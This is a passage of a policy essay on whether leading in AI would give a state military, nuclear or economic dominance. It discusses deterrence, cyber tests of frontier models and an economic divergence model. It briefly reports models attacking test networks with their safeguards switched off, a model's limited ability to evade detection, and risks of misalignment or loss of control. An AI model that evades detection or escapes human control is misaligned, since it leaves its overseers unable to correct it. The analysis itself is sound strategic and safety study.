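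The state then needs a usable application, here a working interceptor design. AI could write the guidance software and simulate thousands of variants overnight. It could do much less to speed up test flights, and it would lack facts that only the rival knows, such as how the rival's decoys behave. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, discusses limits like these in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He points out that if a general privately tosses a coin to choose a plan of attack, no machine can know the choice before the order goes out.

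Production and fielding are slower still. Fearon writes that even if an AI has a brilliant idea for drone swarms, somebody has to build the factories, and then the armed forces have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones, with officers and departments that want different things and keep information to themselves. AI could take over the paperwork, the scheduling and much of the factory design, and robots might one day do the assembly, but there would still be disputes over whose budget pays.

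Even a weapon in service gives dominance only if the rival cannot counter it. AI could help by shortening the time between the rival's first warning and the weapon's arrival. The rival's leaders must also give in, which depends on what they stand to lose as well as on the threat they face.

If an AI lead produces sudden dominance anywhere, it will probably be in cyberwarfare, because software needs no factory and so cyberattacks skip most of the slow steps.

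### Stokes's five mechanisms

Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, studied this conversion problem in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He assumes that AGI exists or soon will, and asks what the United States or China could do with it. He argues that neither would automatically become dominant, because the holder would have to apply AGI to specific, valuable tasks, and sometimes the conversion would fail.

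It would also have to be cost-effective compared with the alternatives, a condition that advocates of racing rarely discuss. Suppose AGI can steer underwater drones that follow a submarine for months. If following one submarine costs more than the rival pays to build another, the state that bought the drones falls behind even if they work perfectly.

Stokes proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power:

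1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
2. more influence over what the world reads, watches and believes
3. new military capabilities
4. large-scale misalignment or loss of control
5. political effects that follow from the rest

Only one of these is directly military. Loss of control would probably make the holder weaker, and the political effects could go either way. Stokes fears AGI could damage social cohesion, at home as well as abroad, so he wants programmes to cushion its effects on society. A country could therefore win the race and end up less powerful than before.

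He divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. Governments would face different choices in each phase, but they might not know which one they were in, because AGI could emerge gradually or out of sight. His advice to Washington covers several phases. He recommends balancing near-term and long-term AI bets, keeping American technology out of China's AI programme, tracking the inputs to AGI and talking to Beijing about it. He also recommends running an exercise on when and how to stop China from getting AGI, and preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. Those preparations would make little sense if the first country to get AGI had an unbeatable lead.

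Stokes calls his method "informed speculation", and he assumes an AGI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. His caution is less certain to apply to a superintelligence, which might find ways to turn an AI lead into military advantage that no human planner has thought of. Even then, a cheaper option would still beat a more expensive one, however clever.

### A rival with nuclear weapons

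Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison omits that Iraq had no nuclear weapons, whereas China, Russia and North Korea have them.

North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a country like that would have been almost helpless against a determined great power without a great-power ally. Fearon argues that its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, because it could destroy some of the attacker's cities without first defeating the attacker's army. He compares older conflicts to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins even if it cares less about the prize. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more. An AI boom that tripled a country's output would therefore help it much more in a conventional war than in a nuclear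 crisis.

To escape this, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all the rival's nuclear forces or a near-perfect defence against whatever survived. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the most detailed argument that AI could provide both. The attacker would have to stop the rival from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and shoot down any remaining missiles. It would also have to overcome its own leaders' horror of using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks each of these is physically possible and that the obstacle has been cost.

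To find submarines, the attacker could cover the oceans with radar satellites, which in some conditions can detect the wake of a moving submarine. Satellites with lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine, and the same radar satellites would look for missile launchers on land. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, objects that physics limits how much of a submarine's engine noise gets through churning seawater. This is a good objection to detecting submarines by sound, but it doesn't apply to detecting their wakes from orbit.

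Fearon's broader objection is that the attacker has to destroy everything at nearly the same moment, using thousands of sensors, missiles and people, in an operation that nobody can rehearse. If the rival has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 100 is only 37%. To raise that to 99%, the attacker would need a 99.99% chance against each launcher. In reality the failures would not be independent, since a single software fault could spoil the whole attack.

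The rival can also make the task harder by building decoys, keeping bombers in the air and hiding weapons in deep bunkers. One of Fearon's colleagues suggests that if submarines can no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the ships that hunt them.

Disabling the rival's command systems looks easier than destroying its weapons. LawAI points out that the weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, though the systems that carry launch orders may be more exposed. Pimpale considers outright hacking of early-warning systems unlikely but thinks AI could find flaws that delay them or make their operators doubt them. Submarine-launched missiles on low trajectories could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, leaving those operators little time to decide. Fearon proposes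 disconnecting the systems from outside networks far more strictly and protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and paper code tables. He adds that the effects of an attack on communications are temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or topple the government before the rival recovered.

Missile defence would have to stop whatever was left. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an idea from the 1980s that the United States later abandoned because of its cost and has now revived in its Golden Dome programme. Fearon replies that missiles can change course unpredictably and travel among decoys, and that bombs can be delivered without missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. A desperate state could even smuggle small bombs into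 the attacker's cities ahead of time. Smuggling is the least reassuring of his countermeasures, because hidden bombs deter only an enemy who suspects they are there, and finding one could start a war.

Pimpale's strongest argument is that AI could make missile defence affordable. During the Cold War, missile defence put the defender at a disadvantage because an interceptor cost more than the missile it stopped. In his illustration, the missile costs $1 million and the interceptor $10 million. If AI cut the leading country's costs but not its rival's, the leader could afford more interceptors than the rival could afford missiles.

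Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, no better than break-even. The $100,000 interceptor he goes on to imagine would require a hundredfold cut. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, research and development took 28 to 48% of spending and administration 21 to 22%. If AI made both of those free, total costs would fall by roughly half to two-thirds. To reach a tenfold cut, production costs would have to fall by 70 to 80% as well. Pimpale has reason to expect some of that, because a star tracker, the instrument a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. But the rival can also respond cheaply, for example with decoys, which cost less than missiles.

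Fearon's argument is stronger, mainly because a leader who ordered the strike would risk losing whole cities if an untried system failed. He is less convincing on timing. Countermeasures take money and years, and he accepts that their speed depends on the rival's politics and organisation. A state with few weapons, poor intelligence and a slow bureaucracy might be vulnerable until it caught up.

Some writers think this style of analysis is out of date. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI beyond human ability to disrupt strategic thought immediately and totally, so that conventional military frameworks no longer apply. Nobody can rule that out, and Fearon says he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the officers in charge of the missiles. But he argues that if a strategist may assume any power physics permits, racing makes no sense either, because no safeguard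 would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with such powers.

### The cyber route

The best evidence for a fast route came on 1 December 2026 from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many cyber defence best practices. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberate weakness for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its test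 networks.

Progress had been very fast. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that no model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test favoured the attacker in three ways: the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. For national power, the safeguards matter least, because a government attacking a rival would switch them off anyway. The lack of defenders matters much more, because a model that is often detected would be effective mainly against networks nobody is watching. When the security company Irregular tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks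 but only 52% on evading detection, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

A company network is also a much easier target than a disconnected nuclear command system, and disabling an army takes more than breaking into a network. The attacker has to find the systems that matter, understand equipment it may never have seen, and stay hidden until the attack, and victims can rebuild afterward. Fearon thinks that if both sides have similar tools, cyberattacks might even make war slightly less likely, because no commander could be sure that a complicated operation would work. He worries more about one side being able to find all the intruders in its own systems while blinding the other's, which would greatly strengthen its conventional forces for a time, but he doesn't know whether that is realistic.

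The effects outside the laboratory have been less dramatic so far. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by late September software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers used cheap open models and exploited no new kinds of weakness. For now, AI-assisted attacks mostly harm organisations that neglect basic security. A rival's nuclear forces are unlikely to be among them, though its power companies and ports may be.

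### Limited wars and political will

In most wars, a state fights for a limited aim, such as a province, a change of government or a bargaining position, and commits only part of its strength. In such wars, technology often matters less than how much each side is willing to suffer. The United States had better weapons than the Taliban for twenty years, but withdrew in 2021. Even in the Gulf War, the model of technological victory, the coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

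Jon Lindsay, a scholar of technology and war at Georgia Tech, argues in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) that AI won't change this. In his view, war remains a destructive form of bargaining, and people still have to judge what is worth fighting for. Machines can observe and shoot but cannot supply the goals. He fears that governments with too much faith in AI will stumble into long, bloody wars that it fails to win. Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI at almost zero, which is much harder to defend after the results of 2026. His argument about war doesn't depend on that estimate, since leaders with a superintelligent adviser would still have to decide how many deaths to accept for a province.

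Proponents can fairly reply that if drones replace soldiers, the leading state loses far fewer lives in a war, and its voters might tolerate the war for longer. An army of machines would have weakened the main American reason for leaving Afghanistan. But it would not have made Afghans want the government that Washington had chosen for them, and having fewer casualties might tempt leaders into more wars of that kind.

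The objection from limited war is also weak in the extreme case. A state that could disarm its rival would seldom need to fight, because it could threaten to. So the objection is a reason not to expect AI superiority to settle every dispute, but it doesn't rebut Pimpale's argument.

### Which kinds of dominance are plausible, and how soon

The most plausible form of military superiority from an AI lead is in hacking and espionage, and it would come soonest. A state could start using a better model against ordinary networks within days or weeks of finishing it, but would probably need months to get into well-defended military ones. It would learn a great deal and could do serious damage in a crisis. But the advantage might last only months. In AISI's 2025 tests, freely downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber skills, and AISI found a narrower gap in early 2026,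 before the latest jumps in capability.

Conventional superiority is also plausible, but it would take years. Drones have already helped their early adopters. Fearon cites Azerbaijan, which used them to help conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Ukraine, which used them to hold back Russia. A leader in AI might field better drones and targeting software in two or three years if existing factories could make them, but new fleets of ships or satellites would probably take closer to a decade. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers must cross open ground under more accurate fire. He expects the largest military effect to come from whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry radically more efficient, which he thinks depends more on a country's government and society than on its AI models.

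The United States is already stronger than almost every country without nuclear weapons, so conventional superiority would add less than it seems to. It would matter most around Taiwan, where better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of a war, or help the United States and its partners sink an invasion fleet. Either outcome would greatly change the regional balance, but it would not let the winner dictate terms to the loser's government.

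The ability to disarm a major nuclear power is the least plausible kind of dominance and the slowest to achieve. In Pimpale's estimates, costs don't fall until the mid-2030s, and the satellites, drones and interceptors would still have to be built, so the late 2030s looks like the earliest date without an intelligence explosion. With one, the designs might be ready years sooner, but the leader would still have to put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit, and other countries would see it happening. World domination in Bostrom's sense is harder still, because the leader would need this advantage over every other nuclear state at once. Russia, for example, is very unlikely to do nothing while America disarms China.

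The leading country would therefore need to stay ahead throughout construction, probably for five years or more, and would be in danger the whole time. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that national leaders act on what they believe a technology can do. A half-built missile shield that would never have worked could still lead a rival to build more warheads, put its forces on higher alert or, at worst, attack first.

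## Whether an AI lead gives lasting economic dominance

A state might not need to disarm its rivals if it became so much richer that they could no longer compete. Something like this happened when the industrial countries pulled away from the rest of the world, a period historians call the Great Divergence. Britain's income per head was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) raises the possibility that AI will bring a second such divergence.

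Leads in single technologies have usually faded as other countries copied them. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Sytsma, an economist at RAND, uses a mathematical model to find out when an AI lead would fade too. The title refers to an economic lead that reinforces itself until rivals can no longer close it. A country only 5% richer than its rival may have such an advantage if the gap keeps compounding, while even a country ten times richer does not have one if the gap is closing.

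### How a lead can feed itself

Sytsma imagines two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them:

- the technology gap, T: how much better the leader's AI is
- the deployment gap, D: how much more work AI does in the leader's economy
- the hardware gap, H: how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centres and power
- the capital gap, K: how much more the leader has of everything else, such as factories and machines

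Better AI is more reliable and cheaper to use, so firms give it more work. Their use gives developers data and experience that help them improve the next model. Better AI and wider use both raise income, which the leader can spend on more chips. Meanwhile, the follower closes the gaps by copying the technology, adopting it in its own firms and building its own data centres.

All the gaps are logarithms, so 0 means parity, 0.7 a twofold lead and 4.6 a hundredfold lead. Leaving out the leader's temporary head start, the yearly changes are roughly:

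change in T = l × D − p × T

change in D = u × T − q × D

change in H = m × Y − s × H

Y is the income gap. The letters l, u and m stand for learning from use, uptake of better AI, and reinvestment of income in hardware. The letters p, q and s are the rates at which the technology, deployment and hardware gaps would close on their own.

Two further conditions, the speed of investment and the supply of hardware, give the model four cases. If investors respond quickly to higher productivity, the income gap is T + D. If they respond slowly, capital lags behind, and the income gap is 0.3 × K + 0.7 × (T + D). When hardware is scarce, the leader can run only as much AI as its chips allow, so H replaces D in the equations for the income gap and technology.

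When hardware is plentiful, the gaps grow if l × u is greater than p × q, meaning that the loop from technology to deployment and back is stronger than the forces that close the two gaps. When hardware is scarce, the loop runs through reinvestment, so the gaps grow if l × m is greater than p × (s − m).

The table gives the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's at the start and after 20 years. It assumes that each gap would close at 20% a year on its own, and that the leader starts 22% ahead in both technology and deployment (or in hardware, where that is scarce). In the two cases with plentiful hardware, l and u are both 0.1 or both 0.3. In the two with scarce hardware, l is 0.3 and m is either 0.05 or 0.1. These numbers are invented, but all lie within Sytsma's ranges.

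| Case | Weaker feedback | Stronger feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast capital, plentiful hardware | 1.5 → 1.06 | 1.5 → 19 |
| Slow capital, plentiful hardware | 1.3 → 1.07 | 1.3 → 11 |
| Fast capital, scarce hardware | 1.5 → 1.2 | 1.5 → 2.2 |
| Slow capital, scarce hardware | 1.3 → 1.2 | 1.3 → 1.5 |

Slow capital delays the outcome without changing its direction. Scarce hardware matters much more. With l and u at 0.3 and plentiful chips, the leader ends up 19 times richer, but with scarce chips and modest reinvestment, the follower almost catches up. The leader can prevent this only by reinvesting heavily. The threshold in this example is an m of 0.08, which in Sytsma's calibration means putting about 8% of national income into AI infrastructure every year. Above that level, the chip shortage helps the leader because the follower can't afford enough chips to catch up.

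An intelligence explosion makes p negative, because the leader uses its better AI to improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it. The technology gap then widens. If it widens at 30% a year, a 22% lead in technology becomes a 55-fold lead within ten years, even if nobody learns anything from deployment.

### The simulations

Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly drawn values. Sytsma based some ranges on history, for example using the spread of smartphones to estimate how fast deployment gaps close, and the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres to estimate how fast hardware gaps close. Reinvestment ranges from 0.3% of national income, roughly what the world now spends on cloud infrastructure, to 10%, a wartime level. Sytsma had no evidence for learning and uptake, so those values range from 0 to 1. The leader's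 head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded.

Sytsma uses the term DEA-100 for runs in which the leader becomes at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years. To get there from parity, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. If it then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, its annual hardware spending would be ten times the follower's entire national income.

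About half of all runs reached this threshold. The share ranged from 39% with a three-month head start and slow capital to 62% with a two-year head start and fast capital. In about a fifth of runs the gaps closed, however long the head start lasted. The rest met Sytsma's test for a decisive economic advantage, but diverged so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer, which few people would call dominance.

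An intelligence explosion occurred in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and learning from deployment drove only two, because deployment that grows that fast usually runs out of chips. In a plain-language summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one.

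In this model, an intelligence explosion is enough to produce a decisive economic advantage but isn't required for one. The headline result, that half of all runs reached a hundredfold gap, is much less informative because it depends on how often the model assumes an explosion. Sytsma drew the technology gap's own growth rate evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which puts an explosion into about five-eighths of the runs. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 78% reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5% of the other 1,500 or so.

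A government can therefore reweight the results to fit its own beliefs. The share of hundredfold outcomes falls from 51% to about 31% if the government puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 35%, and to about 20% if it puts the chance at 20%. Even these figures are probably too high, because an explosion widens the gap only if the follower can't copy the leader's advances quickly.

The top of the range, 0.5, depends heavily on how much the follower can copy. Sytsma starts from AI software that doubles in efficiency every six months, supposes that automated research would make progress four times as fast, counts half of that speed-up as useful to the wider economy, and assumes that a quarter of the remainder survives as a lead over the follower. If only a twentieth survived, the top of the range would be about 0.1. The derivation also seems to contain an error. It produces a fixed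 annual increase in the logarithmic gap, but the model uses that figure as a compound rate. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's, and beyond that point the model exaggerates how fast the gap widens.

A technology gap can widen by itself only if better AI speeds up AI progress enough to keep it accelerating, and the leader gains more from this than rivals recover by copying. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that sustained acceleration would require each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They calculate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They call this a back-of-the-envelope result, and it relies on unreliable reports of how much AI helps engineers. They also think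 the figure is rising. On this evidence, AI had not crossed the threshold by September 2026 but could do so soon.

Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the acceleration might be narrow. AI could become very good at optimising training code without getting much better at the work that earns most of a country's income. A state could then have a runaway lead in AI research without a similar lead in wealth.

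The reinvestment loop is easy to see inside AI companies, which can buy more chips as their models improve, but it is still weak in whole economies. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. Outside investors, not AI revenue, fund most of the laboratories' spending. This lets a country build hardware long before its economy has earned the money, but the building could stop if investors lost confidence.

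### What a follower could do about it

Sytsma also tested two ways the follower could fight back once the leader is five times richer. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and other supplies, slowing both its research and its deployment. In "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other markets through technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on access to platforms. For each policy, the table gives the share of hundredfold gaps it prevented, out of those that would otherwise have opened within the 20 years.

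| Policy and strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Even strong denial works in only about an eighth of explosion runs, and where it fails, it delays the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average. Most of these measures affect deployment and hardware, while the leader's technology keeps improving itself. If the follower acts well before the gap is fivefold, strong denial works in about a quarter of explosion runs.

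Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The runs with an explosion support this better than the runs without one. Without an explosion, strong denial worked almost equally well at any of the earlier starting points, and at a fivefold gap, moving from weak to strong denial tripled the success rate. These percentages rest on only about 80 runs.

Denial on this scale is hard to picture in practice. A country with a fifth of its rival's income would have to cut off that rival's supplies, and the rival would presumably retaliate, a response Sytsma does not model. Denial could work if the follower or an ally controlled something the leader could not replace, such as the lithography machines for advanced chips that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

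A follower would also struggle to know whether it faced a decisive economic advantage. Coefficient Giving models poor countries that adopt AI ten years later than rich ones, while growth in the rich countries speeds up to 18% a year. The delay alone leaves the poor countries with about a fifth of the income they would otherwise have had. After that, the gap could freeze, fade, explode or close, so a government that sees a fivefold gap can't tell from its size whether it will last. The delay between the United States and China would presumably be much shorter, and at 18% growth a one-year delay makes the leader only 18% richer.

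### Frontier or adoption

In Sytsma's model, income depends on deployment as much as on technology, which is a problem for a frontier-first strategy. A country whose AI is 65% better but does 39% less for its economy has no income lead. It also learns less from use, so it may lose its technological lead. A state that moves compute from running today's models to training the next one strengthens its technology but weakens the deployment that also helps improve it.

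In all of Sytsma's runs, the leader starts level or ahead in technology, deployment and hardware. The more realistic worry in Washington is that America leads at the frontier while China leads in adoption. Suppose America's technology starts 22% better and China's deployment 35% greater, with plentiful hardware and the other numbers from the stronger-feedback example above. Under Sytsma's equations, America then loses its technological lead in less than three years, and China pulls steadily further ahead in both technology and deployment.

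If an intelligence explosion makes the technology gap widen by itself at 30% a year, America, from the same starting point, overtakes China in income after about a year and keeps pulling away. The case for putting the frontier ahead of adoption therefore depends on how likely an explosion is. Without one, the frontier is only part of the loop, and a government that neglects adoption to get there first could lose the economic contest.

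In the plain-language summary, Sytsma suggests that winning on deployment and infrastructure may be enough for dominance, and that China's ability to build and adopt at scale gives it a route that export controls on frontier AI would not block. The simulations support this as a possible outcome but not the most likely one, since only 82 of 4,000 runs produced a hundredfold gap without an explosion. A better reason to favor adoption is that a country that uses AI well is richer whether or not its lead compounds.

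A hundredfold income gap would not give the leader world domination either. Sytsma explicitly makes no claim about coercion when describing a decisive economic advantage. A follower can become poorer relative to the leader while growing richer in absolute terms, and it could keep its nuclear deterrent.

### How far to trust the assumptions

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace people in every job. That goes beyond AGI, which might still need human electricians. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, describes a similar long run, in which output grows in line with compute once computers can do all the work essential to growth. If that is right, Sytsma is right to give hardware such a large role.

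The main challenge comes from economists who think some kinds of work will limit total output. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats tasks as links in a chain, where total output depends on the weakest. If a product needs human and automated work in fixed proportions, and machines take over half the labour for free, the workers can move to the other half and double output, but they can't more than double it, however good the machines are. To make a country a hundred times more productive in this way, machines would have to take over 99% of the labour.

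Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model on American data going back to 1950. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes explode, but not until around 2060. They call their numbers preliminary, and they measured which tasks machines have taken over by asking ChatGPT, so the dates deserve little weight. Their explanation for the delay is more convincing. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The large gains arrive only after the vast majority of tasks that hold up production in this way have been automated.

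Sytsma tests a version in which AI replaces people imperfectly, and finds that a decisive economic advantage remains possible. This doesn't answer the weak-links objection, because that version still treats AI and human labour as fairly good substitutes. It sets the elasticity of substitution between them above one, whereas Jones and Tonetti set it below one. When the elasticity is above one, each further increase in deployment counts for more as AI spreads, but when it is below one, each increase counts for less because the work left to people becomes the limit. A lead in deployment would then lose much of its value as it grew.

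The objection weakens as AI takes over more kinds of work, and a superintelligence with capable robots might leave very few steps that depend on people. In the meantime, building permits and shortages of skilled workers could hold back both the leader's economy and its rival's.

Sytsma also holds the strength of every feedback constant for 20 years. At the top of the range, a technology lead of 22% grows over that time into a ratio more than 1,900 digits long, which no real economy could reach. Learning from deployment will probably slow as developers use up the easy lessons, and a follower far behind has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up gets easier as the gap widens, the gap would become very large but remain finite. The model is therefore more useful for judging whether a small lead will start to grow than for predicting how large it will get.

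Two more of the model's assumptions favour the leader: AI systems do their jobs reliably, and they stay under human control. In the model, deploying more of them is therefore always good for the country that does it. If the systems had hidden faults, the country that relied on them most would suffer most. Jones argues that weak links make this worse, because damage to one, such as the financial system, can do great harm to everything that depends on it.

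The blocs also don't trade goods with each other, and no third country exists. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines both assumptions. If growth keeps accelerating, the largest economy pulls away from the others, but countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. America produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could outgrow it as a bloc unless America's share first rose above half. Forethought thinks a leader in AI could plausibly reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and America and its allies together already produce more than half.

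Forethought finds the spread of technology a harder problem. An American superintelligence would be most valuable in combination with factories, raw materials and workers, and most of those are abroad. American companies would compete to sell its services to a German manufacturer, for example, and the resulting advanced robots would be in Germany, where they would build the next generation. To stop this, Washington would have to ban its own companies from making some of the most profitable sales in history, and accept lower income at home so that other countries fell further behind. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a concerted effort of this kind. The White House instead has a policy of exporting American AI.

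## How quickly others can catch up

A lead in AI helps a state dominate others only if the lead lasts longer than the state takes to turn it into power. If a country takes three years to field better drones and its rival matches the underlying AI in nine months, the rival has more than two years to build its own drones or find a way to stop the other country's. The time needed to turn a lead into power ranges from months for hacking to five years or more for a missile shield.

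### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose the leader is six months ahead when it automates AI research and makes it ten times faster. By the time the follower reaches the same point six months later, the leader has done another five years' worth of research at the old pace. If the follower's research also becomes ten times faster, the leader stays five years ahead, measured at the old pace, but the follower still reaches each milestone six months after the leader.

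Both sides of the debate can therefore cite the same lead. People who agree with Aschenbrenner measure it by how much research it allows, while sceptics measure it in calendar time. Measured by research, a lead of two to three years would equal the 20 to 30 years that he thinks separated the coalition's weapons from Iraq's in 1991. Which measure matters depends on the slowest step in using the lead. Writing hacking tools is mostly research, so a six-month lead that allows five extra years of research could be overwhelming while it lasts. Interceptors also need factories and rocket launches, and a state can't fit five years of those into six months just because its research is faster.

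The follower may not speed up as much as the leader, though. If it has fewer chips and manages only a fivefold speed-up, it needs another 18 months to match what the leader achieves in its first year of automated research, and the delay keeps growing. If it steals the leader's model, the delay could shrink to days.

### How far behind Chinese models are

In November 2026 Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the American laboratories were six to nine months ahead. He doesn't explain how he got that figure, but it is close to most of the measurements.

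Testers usually give American and Chinese models the same tasks, find the American model that did about as well as a new Chinese one, and count the months between the two releases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this for a model from the Chinese company Z.ai in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AISI compared hacking skills in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi is a series of models from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company.

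| Chinese model | Tested on | American model at about the same level | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | All subjects | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Hacking | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 4 months |

In April 2026, CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14 months.

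The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the test. On one set of public high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%, too close to tell them apart. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 60.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Keeping a test private prevents developers from training on its problems, deliberately or not, as they can with public ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's own figures in July showed Kimi K3 beating Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks. But the British and American institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest frontier models at hacking.

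Gaps stated in percentages can also mislead. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the US-China gap at 2.7%, and China Daily, a state newspaper, put it at around 3% in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Neither figure converts into months. On a test where most models already score above 90%, a 3% difference can hide a large difference on harder work.

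The gap has widened sharply on another measure, an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. On 8 December 2026 the best Chinese model scored 47, 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, compared with a gap of four points in January, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Part of the increase is due to a change in late October, when Artificial Analysis made the index harder by adding more private questions and more long, complex tasks. A Kimi model that ranked fourth in the world on the old version was only 12th on the new one, according to 祁瑞峰's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026). But on the new version alone, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

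Gaining 18 points takes about three months at the American pace and more than a year and a half at the Chinese pace. One month of scores is far too little to project either pace, because scores jump whenever a company releases a model. Still, CAISI's method measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and the follower will need longer than that to catch up if the leader is speeding up and the follower isn't.

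Release dates can also mislead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that the company gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. A government using AI for military advantage would have even less reason to show outsiders its best model.

### How far behind China is in compute

Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds the same ratio using customs records. Of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

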